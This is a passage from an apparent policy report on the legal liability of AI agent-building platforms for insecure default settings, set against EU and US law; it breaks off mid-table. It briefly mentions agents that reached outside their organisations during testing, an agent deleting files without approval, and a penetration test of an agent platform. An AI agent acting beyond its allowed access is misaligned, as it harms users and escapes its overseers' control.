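The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, extends this approach to most connected products, including software sold on its own. Its recitals justify the Act much as others argue for vendor responsibility, by describing users who lack the understanding and information to choose secure products or use them securely (Council of the European Union, 2024).

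The Cyber Resilience Act requires that products "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", as reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*. Customers must also be able to reset a product to its original state, which would help a company that inherited an agent with years of forgotten changes. The Act requires automatic security updates where appropriate, on by default and with an easy way to opt out.

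The Act does not list safe settings. The duty applies "where applicable" and depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which must cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. For an app builder, this would lead to a dispute over "Anyone with the link" as a default. A vendor could argue that people publish apps because they want visitors. A regulator could answer that people also foreseeably build staff directories and patient lists, as Red Access and Claroc found, and that if apps started private, someone who made a game could open it to visitors with one click. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but technical standards and enforcement will have to settle it.

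A manufacturer and a business customer may agree to depart from the duty to provide a secure default if the product is tailor-made. According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Tailor-Made Products*, the product must be fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, and the two sides must have explicitly agreed to different contract terms. The only other duty they can vary is the one to supply security updates free of charge.

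A mass-market agent builder would not qualify for the exception, even if its standard terms had every customer accept loose settings. A consultancy that built an agent for one hospital might, if the hospital agreed. The exception therefore applies roughly where the objection about purpose is strongest, when the customer and the use are known and the buyer has seen the terms, though it still assumes that the buyer understands them.

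### Dates and penalties

The Act entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty to supply a secure default starts on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

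Reporting may miss many of the leaks described in earlier sections. A vendor that regards an open app as "expected behavior", as Replit's chief executive did, will probably argue that the software has no flaw to report.

The Act also exempts products put on the market before its main application date from the secure-default duty, unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Amazon and Microsoft made a similar exception for old accounts when they changed their defaults. For software that changes every week, whether the duty applies will depend largely on when a series of small updates counts as a substantial modification.

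### Open-source software under the Act

Giving a product away doesn't exempt a vendor from the Cyber Resilience Act. The definition of a manufacturer in Springlex's copy of the text covers anyone who markets a product under their own name "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". The Act covers free and open-source software only if somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares code without trying to earn money from it has no duties under the Act.

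Foundations have an intermediate position. The Act calls an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it gives lasting support to open-source software that others will use commercially. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some problems, but it doesn't have to supply a secure default and can't be fined. OpenClaw's foundation would probably count as one.

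A company that packages and sells the same code is a manufacturer with the full set of duties. This division fits how defaults reach users, since the company can change the settings and has income to pay for the work. But when people download a project directly, nobody has a legal duty to make its defaults safe.

### Whether a hosted agent builder is covered

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software, hardware and remote data processing. Remote data processing is work done on distant computers that a product needs for one of its functions, and it counts only if the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for its design. For example, a thermostat's phone app and the manufacturer's server behind it are one product.

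The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act leave cloud services that people use only through a browser to another EU law, the NIS2 directive, because the vendor supplies no product for the remote service to support. NIS2 requires larger cloud companies to manage risks to the systems they run, but it doesn't require as explicitly that they give customers secure default settings.

The boundary is difficult enough that the European Commission has explained it twice. Its *FAQs on the CRA* and its 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, both cover scope before the Act's other duties. Based on the Act's text, the products in this report would probably divide as follows.

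| What someone supplies | Probable position |
|---|---|
| An agent builder that people use only in a browser | Outside the Act |
| A phone or desktop app for building agents, with the vendor's servers behind it | Covered, including the server functions the app needs |
| A coding tool that a company supplies commercially for installation | Covered |
| An open-source agent from volunteers with no commercial activity | Outside the Act |
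| An open-source agent that a company packages and sells | Covered, with the company as manufacturer |
| An agent that an employer builds for its own staff | Outside the Act, because nobody puts it on the market |

Oddly, Marta could build the same agent with the same defaults in a browser or in the vendor's phone app, but only the app would clearly trigger the duty to supply a secure configuration. In practice the Act may also affect the browser version, since a vendor that offers both would have little reason to maintain two sets of defaults. But a company that offers only a website could keep a public default without breaching the Act, and several of the builders that leaked data work mainly through a website.

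### Public by default under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied a more specific rule about exposure since 2018. Article 25(2) requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. In particular, the data must not by default become "accessible without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons".

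The article seems to forbid a staff directory that anyone on the internet can open. The "individual" is the person the data describe. Marta's pressing publish would not satisfy the rule, because her colleagues have not intervened.

However, Article 25 binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which for Marta's agent is her employer. The platform vendor is normally a processor, which handles data on the employer's behalf. Processors must also keep data secure, but Article 25 does not apply to them, and the GDPR's recitals only encourage software makers to keep data protection in mind.

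The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, advises controllers that use ready-made software to assess it and switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit their purpose. In effect, each employer has to write its own hardening guide. A large company's lawyers can do that, but a clinic with six staff would have to discover, for instance, that a Replit app made in a personal workspace is public by default.

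The article has more force when the platform is itself the controller. Ireland's regulator fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, in cases about children's data that included accounts set to public by default. The fines also covered other breaches, so the amounts can't be attributed to the defaults alone. The cases show that a regulator can treat a public default as unlawful even when users can change it, although Lovable and Replit cited users' ability to change the setting in their defence. Instagram and TikTok, however, decided how to use the children's data, while an agent platform can usually say that its customer decides.

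An employer can pass some of the pressure on to vendors, because the GDPR allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. A bank, for example, can refuse to buy a tool that publishes openly. This has less effect on tools that employees adopt without telling anyone, which were the ones Red Access set out to find.

### When a builder becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, which includes putting it into service for its own use. A deployer uses the system at work. Marta's employer could therefore be both the provider and the deployer of her agent. Since she builds it as part of her job, these duties would normally fall on the company, not on her.

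Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment and decisions about promotion or dismissal. For an agent that reports leave balances, the employer mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

Marta could cross that line by adding one sentence to her agent's instructions, telling it to rank job applicants as well. This would change the tool's purpose from general to high-risk, and under Article 25 of the AI Act, whoever makes such a change becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Her employer would then need a risk management process, human oversight, activity records and suitable cybersecurity.

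The platform vendor would normally have to help the employer with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the employer with the duties but without the documents needed to carry them out. A setting that blocked recruitment tasks until an administrator approved them would protect the employer better, but the Act doesn't require one.

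The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

The AI Act also has no general rule that AI systems must ship with safe defaults. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, which could include an approval step. Most agents built by non-experts are not in the high-risk category, regardless of how much data they can access.

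### Official guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first guidance on agents from these five countries.

The central advice in the Five Eyes agencies' joint guidance is for organisations that adopt agents. According to TinyFish, which quotes the guidance, they should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and prioritise containing and being able to reverse damage over efficiency. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), they should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks.

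By that standard, Marta's agent should not exist in its present form, because it can read every salary and delete records. The advice is sound, but following it often means undoing a vendor's default. For example, an employer that wants narrow access in Copilot Studio has to train its builders to switch off unneeded tools in every new MCP connection, or restrict the connections centrally. CISA told manufacturers in 2023 that the complexity of security settings should not be the customer's problem, but customers now do much of the work of configuring agents securely.

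One reason may be the guidance's intended readers. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* notes that the guidance is aimed at high-impact systems for governments and critical infrastructure. Governments and infrastructure operators have security staff who can review an agent before it runs. Forrester expects others to adopt the guidance, and Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organisations to start keeping records of how they reduce the risks. Crowell & Moring is a law firm and has an interest in recommending such records, but they would help an employer that later had to explain why an agent had so much access.

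Singapore had published a framework for agents in January 2026. It is also voluntary and is addressed mainly to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that these organisations limit each agent to the tools and data its task requires and decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It also warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much once it has worked well for a while. The falling refusal rates among Anthropic's testers are consistent with that warning.

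NIST, the American standards institute, is at an earlier stage. It asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026, and the next month proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. The project addresses the problem behind Marta's login, which is that a database can't distinguish her from an agent using her account. It could give vendors a common way to offer each agent its own limited account, but such a standard wouldn't require them to make that account the default.

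## Liability when a default causes harm: European and American law

Regulators enforce the rules in the previous section, and the fines go to the state. People whose data has leaked must rely on liability law for compensation.

Suppose Daniel, who works in customer service at Marta's company, builds an agent that answers questions about orders and complaints. He keeps every default, so the agent uses his login and anyone with its web address can open it. A stranger finds the address and copies the records of 3,000 customers, including names, home addresses and notes on complaints, a few of which mention an illness.

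Most of the customers suffer only worry. One loses €2,000 to a fraudster who used the notes to pose as the company, and another develops an anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses. The company spends €150,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers, and a competitor gets the company's discount list. Daniel probably won't have to pay, because employers are normally liable for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work. The customers can seek compensation from the company or the platform vendor, and the company can try to recover its own losses from the vendor.

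### When EU law treats a default as a defect

Since the 1980s, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they took care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces the old rules and makes clear that software is a product, including software used over the internet. It therefore covers an agent builder that runs only in a browser, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover. It treats open-source software much as that Act does, so a business that packages and sells OpenClaw could be liable, but unpaid volunteers are not.

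A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including several listed in the Directive that bear on defaults. One is the needs of the people the product is meant for. A vendor that advertises to people who have never written code will struggle to argue that Daniel should have known what a service account is. Another is the product's foreseeable use, which includes some careless use, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating.

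Warnings count as part of how the vendor presents the product, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor therefore couldn't rely only on a warning that Daniel dismissed.

The Directive also bars courts from finding a product defective solely because a better version exists or came later. Without that rule, a vendor's lawyers might advise against tightening a default because the change could look like an admission that the old one was defective.

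The vendor's best defence would be that the audience setting did what its label described and that many agents have to be public. That argument is good for a tool that makes chatbots for shop websites, but much weaker for one sold for internal work, with a menu of company databases to connect to.

### Evidence and later changes

A customer who sues the vendor has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. This is hard because the vendor holds the logs and knows how its other customers use the product. The Directive lets a customer with a plausible claim ask the court to order disclosure. The court can make the vendor compile documents that don't yet exist and present them clearly. Daniel's customers might ask how many builders had kept the default audience setting and whether anyone had complained about it.

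If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, those rules could include the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to supply a secure default. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The vendor can rebut each presumption, and courts must protect its trade secrets.

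Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if a defect arose after the product left their control. This defence rarely protects the vendor of a hosted tool, because the Directive treats a product as under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A vendor that launched with a closed default and later loosened it in an update would remain liable for the resulting harm.

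The employer could also be liable as a manufacturer. A company takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. A modification is generally substantial if it gives the product a purpose that the vendor's risk assessment had not foreseen. Daniel's instructions and database connection probably don't qualify, because people are supposed to customise an agent builder.

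But the Directive also counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A court could treat the agent as the employer's product and the vendor's tool as one of its components. An injured customer could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two would divide it between themselves. The vendor could argue that the fault lay in the agent's design, not the component, but this would be difficult if the fault was in a setting the vendor had chosen.

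### Which products and countries the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old directive, so the new rules do not cover an agent builder launched in 2023 until its maker substantially modifies it. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is unclear when small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

Each EU country also has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December, and several will miss that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had draft laws. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's justice ministry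 published a draft only on 23 October, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). A directive doesn't normally give one private party a direct claim against another, so customers in a late country will rely mainly on existing law for now.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

The rules on proof favour Daniel's customers, but the Directive limits the losses they can claim for. It compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work.

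A leak is none of these, because the customers' data still exists but other people now have it. The Directive distinguishes leaks from the destruction of data, and under the Directive purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability. The customer with the anxiety disorder might have a claim, but the one who lost €2,000 to the fraudster probably wouldn't. The employer can't claim for its costs or its discount list.

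The Directive would be more useful against an agent that destroys things. If a personal assistant deleted someone's family photos under a default that let it act without asking, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, and the vendor could not exclude that claim by contract.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the Directive makes companies liable when agents sold under their own brand harm people, but not when those agents lose money. It also reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. If an agent can make payments without approval by default, the customer may therefore bear the loss from a bad payment.

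### GDPR claims against the employer

Daniel's customers have a better claim under the GDPR. Article 82 entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach to compensation, even if the damage isn't financial. The employer is the obvious defendant because it is the controller of the records.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. The court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. Daniel's employer would have to justify using an agent that opened without a login, and having kept the default setting is a weak justification.

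A German case concerned a Facebook setting that, by default, let anyone look up users by phone number. Strangers used the feature to collect data on about 533 million users. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself be damage, and suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation for that alone. It also indicated that the default had probably broken the GDPR's rule against using more data than necessary, but left the lower court to decide. If all 3,000 of Daniel's customers sued, they could claim €300,000 at €100 each.

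The table compares the customers' and the employer's options in Europe, assuming the new product rules apply and the employer broke the GDPR.

| Loss | Product Liability Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about misuse | Not covered | Possible claim |
| Diagnosed anxiety disorder | Possible claim | Possible claim |
| €2,000 lost to a fraudster | Not covered | Possible claim |
| The employer's €150,000 in costs | Not covered | No claim of its own |
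| The employer's discount list | Not covered | Not covered |

Facebook was the controller in the German case, but an agent vendor is normally a processor. A processor is liable only if it breaks the duties the GDPR places on processors or ignores the employer's lawful instructions. Those duties include keeping data secure, so customers could argue that a public default breached them. The vendor would reply that the employer controlled the setting. If a court found both responsible, the employer could pay the customers and then recover the vendor's share, subject to any limits in their contract.

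### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law for harm from AI, which the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* summarises. The law would have created a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the harm, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. A parliamentary research study recommended a broader law on all software, while the consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

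Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability proposal back. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports on a debate in October 2026, in which the Commission's representative blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and pointed out that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover parts of the subject. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari thinks the AI Act is enough and accused supporters of more regulation of living on another planet.

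Benifei is right about the gap, but the old proposal would have done little for Daniel's customers. A customer-service agent is not usually high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the GDPR already makes the employer prove that its security was adequate. The presumption might have helped those customers show that a careless vendor had caused the leak. The renewed debate is also mostly about problems other than the settings that customers inherit. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) focuses on agents that reached outside organisations while AI companies were testing them.

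### American contracts and purely financial losses

If the same leak happened in the United States, the employer would start with its contract. Business software contracts commonly disclaim unstated promises about quality and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They also cap the remaining liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. An employer that had paid $10,000 for licences in that period and then spent $150,000 on the leak could recover at most $10,000 under such a cap. Courts usually enforce these terms between businesses, though exceptions, such as for gross negligence, vary by state.

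Under the economic loss rule, an employer that loses only money because a product failed generally can't sue for negligence and has to rely on its contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that businesses can negotiate warranties and prices to deal with such risks. That reasoning fits two companies with lawyers, but not a small firm that clicks "accept" on a vendor's standard terms.

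The customers never agreed to the vendor's contract, so its cap doesn't bind them. But most of them have lost only money or peace of mind, and state courts disagree about whether the economic loss rule blocks claims over leaked data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees sued a medical centre after thieves stole their data from it. Pennsylvania's highest court sided with the employees, holding that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, even if the only loss is financial. The ruling was about the organisation that held the data, not the company that made its software, so Daniel's customers would have a stronger case against his employer than against the vendor.

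Federal courts also require concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages over the inaccurate marks. Daniel's customers could at least show that a stranger copied their records. People whose records were accessible but not copied would have a much weaker case.

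Some state laws let people claim damages without proving a loss. In California, people can claim roughly $100 to $800 each if certain kinds of sensitive data leak because a business failed to take reasonable security measures. This claim, too, is normally against the business that held the data.

### Was a closed default a reasonable alternative?

The customers could instead argue that the vendor's product had a defective design. Many American courts use a test from the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.

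The audience setting does badly on this test. The vendor could have started every agent as private and let builders open it with one click, at almost no cost. Rivals' products would help prove this, as would a case like Grok Build, whose maker reported that its own employees' accounts started with the closed setting.

The login is harder to decide, because end-user credentials don't suit scheduled agents. The customers would do better to propose end-user credentials as the default for chat agents only, with sign-in required.

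Even a convincing alternative might not win the case. American courts have traditionally counted only physical objects as products, and they disagree about whether software is one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Daniel's customers have no comparable injury, and product liability mainly compensates people for harm to their bodies or property. As in the EU, the customers could probably show that the public default was a poor design, but most of them couldn't recover their losses through product liability.

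### FTC cases over insecure settings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even when the victims have no good legal claim of their own. It has brought several cases over insecure settings.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet, cameras (2013) | A faulty login setting let strangers watch private video, and a hacker posted links to nearly 700 live feeds | Settlement with a security programme and 20 years of outside assessments |
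| ASUS, routers (2016) | Routers shared the login "admin", and a preselected option opened attached storage to anyone online; hackers reached more than 12,900 storage devices | Settlement with a security programme and 20 years of outside assessments |
| D-Link, cameras and routers (2017) | Camera software had a built-in "guest" login, among other flaws | Settlement in 2019 with a security programme and 10 years of outside assessments |

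TRENDnet's problem was mainly a software fault, since its cameras didn't require a login even when owners had chosen that setting. The ASUS case is much closer to Daniel's because ASUS suggested the open option on its set-up screen. The FTC alleged that the screen didn't give people enough information to judge that option.

That allegation matters because the FTC can call a practice unfair only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. A vendor will argue that anyone can avoid harm from a setting they can change with one click, but the FTC's approach in ASUS suggests that people can't reasonably avoid a risk the vendor doesn't explain on the screen.

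In an earlier case, from 2011, the FTC alleged that FrostWire, a file-sharing app for Android phones, started sharing people's photos, videos and documents with strangers as soon as they installed it. The settlement barred the company from using defaults like that. It is probably the best precedent for an app builder that publishes to everyone by default, because it concerned software and required the default itself to change.

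But these cases all settled, so no court decided that the defaults were illegal. The TRENDnet, ASUS and D-Link settlements also gave victims no compensation. In the D-Link case, a judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim in 2017 because the agency had not identified anyone whose data an intruder had accessed. The FTC could have refiled the claim with more detail, but it settled its remaining claims. A regulator that finds thousands of open agents may therefore need evidence that somebody has used one to harm a consumer.

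It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a default in an agent-building tool. Until one does, lawyers will have to argue from cases like Facebook's and D-Link's. An important difference is that those companies supplied the finished product, while an agent vendor can point to the later roles of the builder and the employer.

### The 2023 plan to make software makers liable

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed to change the American position. It criticised vendors that ship products with insecure default configurations and promised to work with Congress on a liability law. The law would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses.

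Congress had passed no such law when the administration left office in January 2025. The next administration loosened government purchasing rules by withdrawing the requirement that software makers attest to secure practices.

The strategy also promised a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they follow recognised practices. In a 2024 paper for the legal publication Lawfare, Jim Dempsey proposed combining a safe harbour with a minimum standard. A maker would be liable if its product had any weakness on a list of known, avoidable ones. It would not be liable for flaws that are harder to find if it had followed good development practices.

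Defaults suit the first part of Dempsey's plan better than the second. A shared password or a public audience setting is easy to list and check. But a vendor could follow excellent coding practices and still choose to publish every agent to the open web, because that is a business decision rather than a coding error. A safe harbour based only on development practices could therefore protect the vendor of Daniel's agent.

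Ohio's safe harbour, in force since 2018, gives businesses that hold data a defence against some claims over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised framework.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The most detailed current proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. Its sponsors' main examples are chatbots and the deaths of teenagers (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*), but the bill covers almost any AI system.

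The bill would let people sue an AI developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous. It applies the same reasonable-alternative test to defective design, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". The biggest change for Daniel's customers is that the bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so the customer who lost money to the fraudster would no longer face the economic loss rule.

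Warnings would have to suit what an ordinary user knows. Developers need not warn about obvious risks, but it is hardly obvious to someone like Daniel that a chatbot will read a database using his access rights.

Under the bill, a deployer (anyone who uses or operates an AI system) takes on a developer's liability only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. An employer that leaves every default alone has done neither, so the court must dismiss it if the developer is also in the case and able to pay. But if the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the employer can be liable in its place and may try to recover the money later.

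This puts nearly all the liability for an inherited default on the vendor, whereas the GDPR puts most of it on the employer. But the bill has no rule for people who build agents with somebody else's tool. It defines a developer to include anyone who "designs" an AI system for their own commercial use, and Daniel arguably designed one. If a court regarded his agent as a separate AI system, his employer would be a developer with full liability.

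The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. It doesn't specify whether a cap at one year's fees is unreasonable. It is also unclear whether the employer could sue over its own costs, because the bill refers to harm to businesses but lists only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers as those who may bring a case.

*New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raises a fairness concern. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, so vendors could be liable for defaults they chose before it passed.

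The bill has made little progress since its introduction on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee that day, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Objections to software liability

Cost is the most common objection. A large vendor can insure itself and pay lawyers, but one successful claim by thousands of people could close a start-up. The Product Liability Directive gives small software makers limited protection. Their contracts can stop a manufacturer that uses their code from passing claims back to them, but injured people can still sue either company. The 2023 strategy's proposed ban on disclaimers would have applied only to companies with market power.

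Neither answer helps a small vendor that sells directly to builders. But it could greatly reduce its risk by making agents private by default, which costs far less than finding every flaw in its code. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against liability for coding errors than against liability for a public default.

Critics also complain that standards such as "reasonable care" are too vague to follow, and American courts have some sympathy with them. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. A published list of forbidden defaults would be clearer, as the laws on shared passwords are. But a list dates quickly and can't easily cover settings that depend on an agent's purpose. A court can consider the purpose, but the vendor learns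 whether a default was reasonable only after it has caused harm.

The last objection is that users will take less care if somebody else pays. This is unconvincing for Daniel, who never noticed the setting and so didn't weigh the risk of a lawsuit. But his employer can train staff, restrict the tool and check which agents are running, and it may do less of this if the vendor carries the risk.

European law keeps that incentive, because customers can still sue the employer under the GDPR. The AI LEAD Act would weaken it, because an employer that never looked at its agents' settings could be dismissed from the case as long as the vendor was able to pay, at least if the court treated the employer as a deployer. Tightening a default wouldn't increase an employer's liability, though, because under the bill a change that only reduces risk isn't a substantial modification.

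## Which party is best placed to set each default

After a leak like Daniel's, EU law mostly makes the employer pay, while the AI LEAD Act would mostly make the vendor pay. Legal scholars have a theory for deciding which party should pay, and it starts with how cheaply each could have prevented the harm.

### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, set out the theory in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Tort law decides who pays when one person harms another, usually outside a contract. Calabresi wanted the law to keep down the total cost of accidents. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, divide that total into three parts: the harm plus the cost of preventing it, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of running the system.

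The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, and Calabresi would make that party pay whether or not it was careless. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and then to act on that comparison.

A court in Venice reasoned this way in 2003, after a girl fell against the glass wall of her school gym. She could have protected herself only by missing the class, while the school could have installed unbreakable glass, as it did after the accident. The judge added that the school could take out insurance or pass the cost on to its users. A platform vendor can similarly spread the cost of leaks across its customers through its prices.

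The theory is harder to apply to agents because no single party has both the knowledge and the power that the test requires. The vendor can change a default for every customer at once, but Marta knows best who her agent is for. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) cites earlier work that distinguishes the party best at weighing the costs from the party best able to act on the result.

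Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also object that if either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows whose precautions are cheaper, neither can predict whom a court will blame. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so both take too little care. They conclude that fines work better than lawsuits here, because a party that breaks a safety rule pays even if no accident follows. They assume an ideal regulator and leave aside the risk that companies will influence a real one.

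In 2025, IBM researchers tested an agent-building platform whose developers had put few limits on the code that agents could run (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). The developers assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use, but users could publish one straight to a public web address. Users could just as easily assume that the platform was already safe. Naming one party in advance to set each default would prevent developers and users from each relying on the other to do it.

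### Penalty defaults

Contracts leave gaps, and courts need default rules to fill them. The usual advice is to pick the rule that most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes set a "penalty default", a rule that the better-informed party dislikes. That party must then ask for a different rule, which reveals what it knows.

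The classic example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle for longer because a carrier was slow to deliver its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were making a new one. The court refused the miller's claim for lost profits, since the carrier had no reason to know that a delay would keep the mill idle. Under that rule, a miller who would lose a lot from a delay has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

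A closed audience setting is a penalty default against the builder, who knows the agent's purpose. Marta must ask for a public agent, and from her request the vendor and the administrator learn which agents to check. The vendor knows more about the risks, so the penalty for those should fall on the vendor. For example, the law could make the vendor liable for a loose default unless it had explained the danger on the screen where the builder chose the setting. The FTC's complaint against ASUS came close to this.

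Penalty defaults work only on people who know about them. A business that ships goods every week learns the carrier's rules, but a first-time builder doesn't study the terms of use. A clause that makes Marta responsible for a setting she never saw would just move the loss onto her. If the agent is closed by default, she learns the rule quickly because her colleagues can't get in.

### Who knows, who can act and who gains

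| | Vendor | Administrator | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk | Best: knows what each setting does and can see problems across customers | Partly, with training | Usually little |
| Knows the purpose | In outline, from connected data and templates | For the agents they have reviewed | Best |
| Can change the setting | For all customers | For one organisation, if the vendor supplies a control | For one agent |
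| Gains from a loose setting | More use, quicker sign-ups | Fewer requests for help | A working agent sooner |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents agents already in use, describes an agent made with a business platform as a joint product of the platform and the business user. Neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. If one party set every default, it would therefore set some without the necessary knowledge.

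The last row is a reason to supervise vendors, since banks undid a protective default when they profited from removing it. The administrator has the least to gain from a loose setting, but many builders have no administrator.

### An illustrative comparison of open and closed defaults

Suppose a vendor has to choose the default audience for N new agents, of which a share p should be public and the rest private.

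If the default is open, the builders of private agents have to change it. Changing the setting costs k in time and effort. A share s of these builders should change it but don't, and each agent they leave open causes an expected loss of e. The total cost is:

N(1 − p)[(1 − s)k + s·e]

If the default is closed, the builders of public agents have to change it. A share t of them don't, and each agent they leave closed causes an expected loss of f, such as missed customers. The total cost is:

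N·p[(1 − t)k + t·f]

Take N = 1,000, s = 0.3, t = 0.05, k = $20 and f = $500.

| Share that should be public (p) | Cost of an open default | Cost of a closed default | Closed is cheaper if e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $11,200 + 240e | $8,800 | Any amount |
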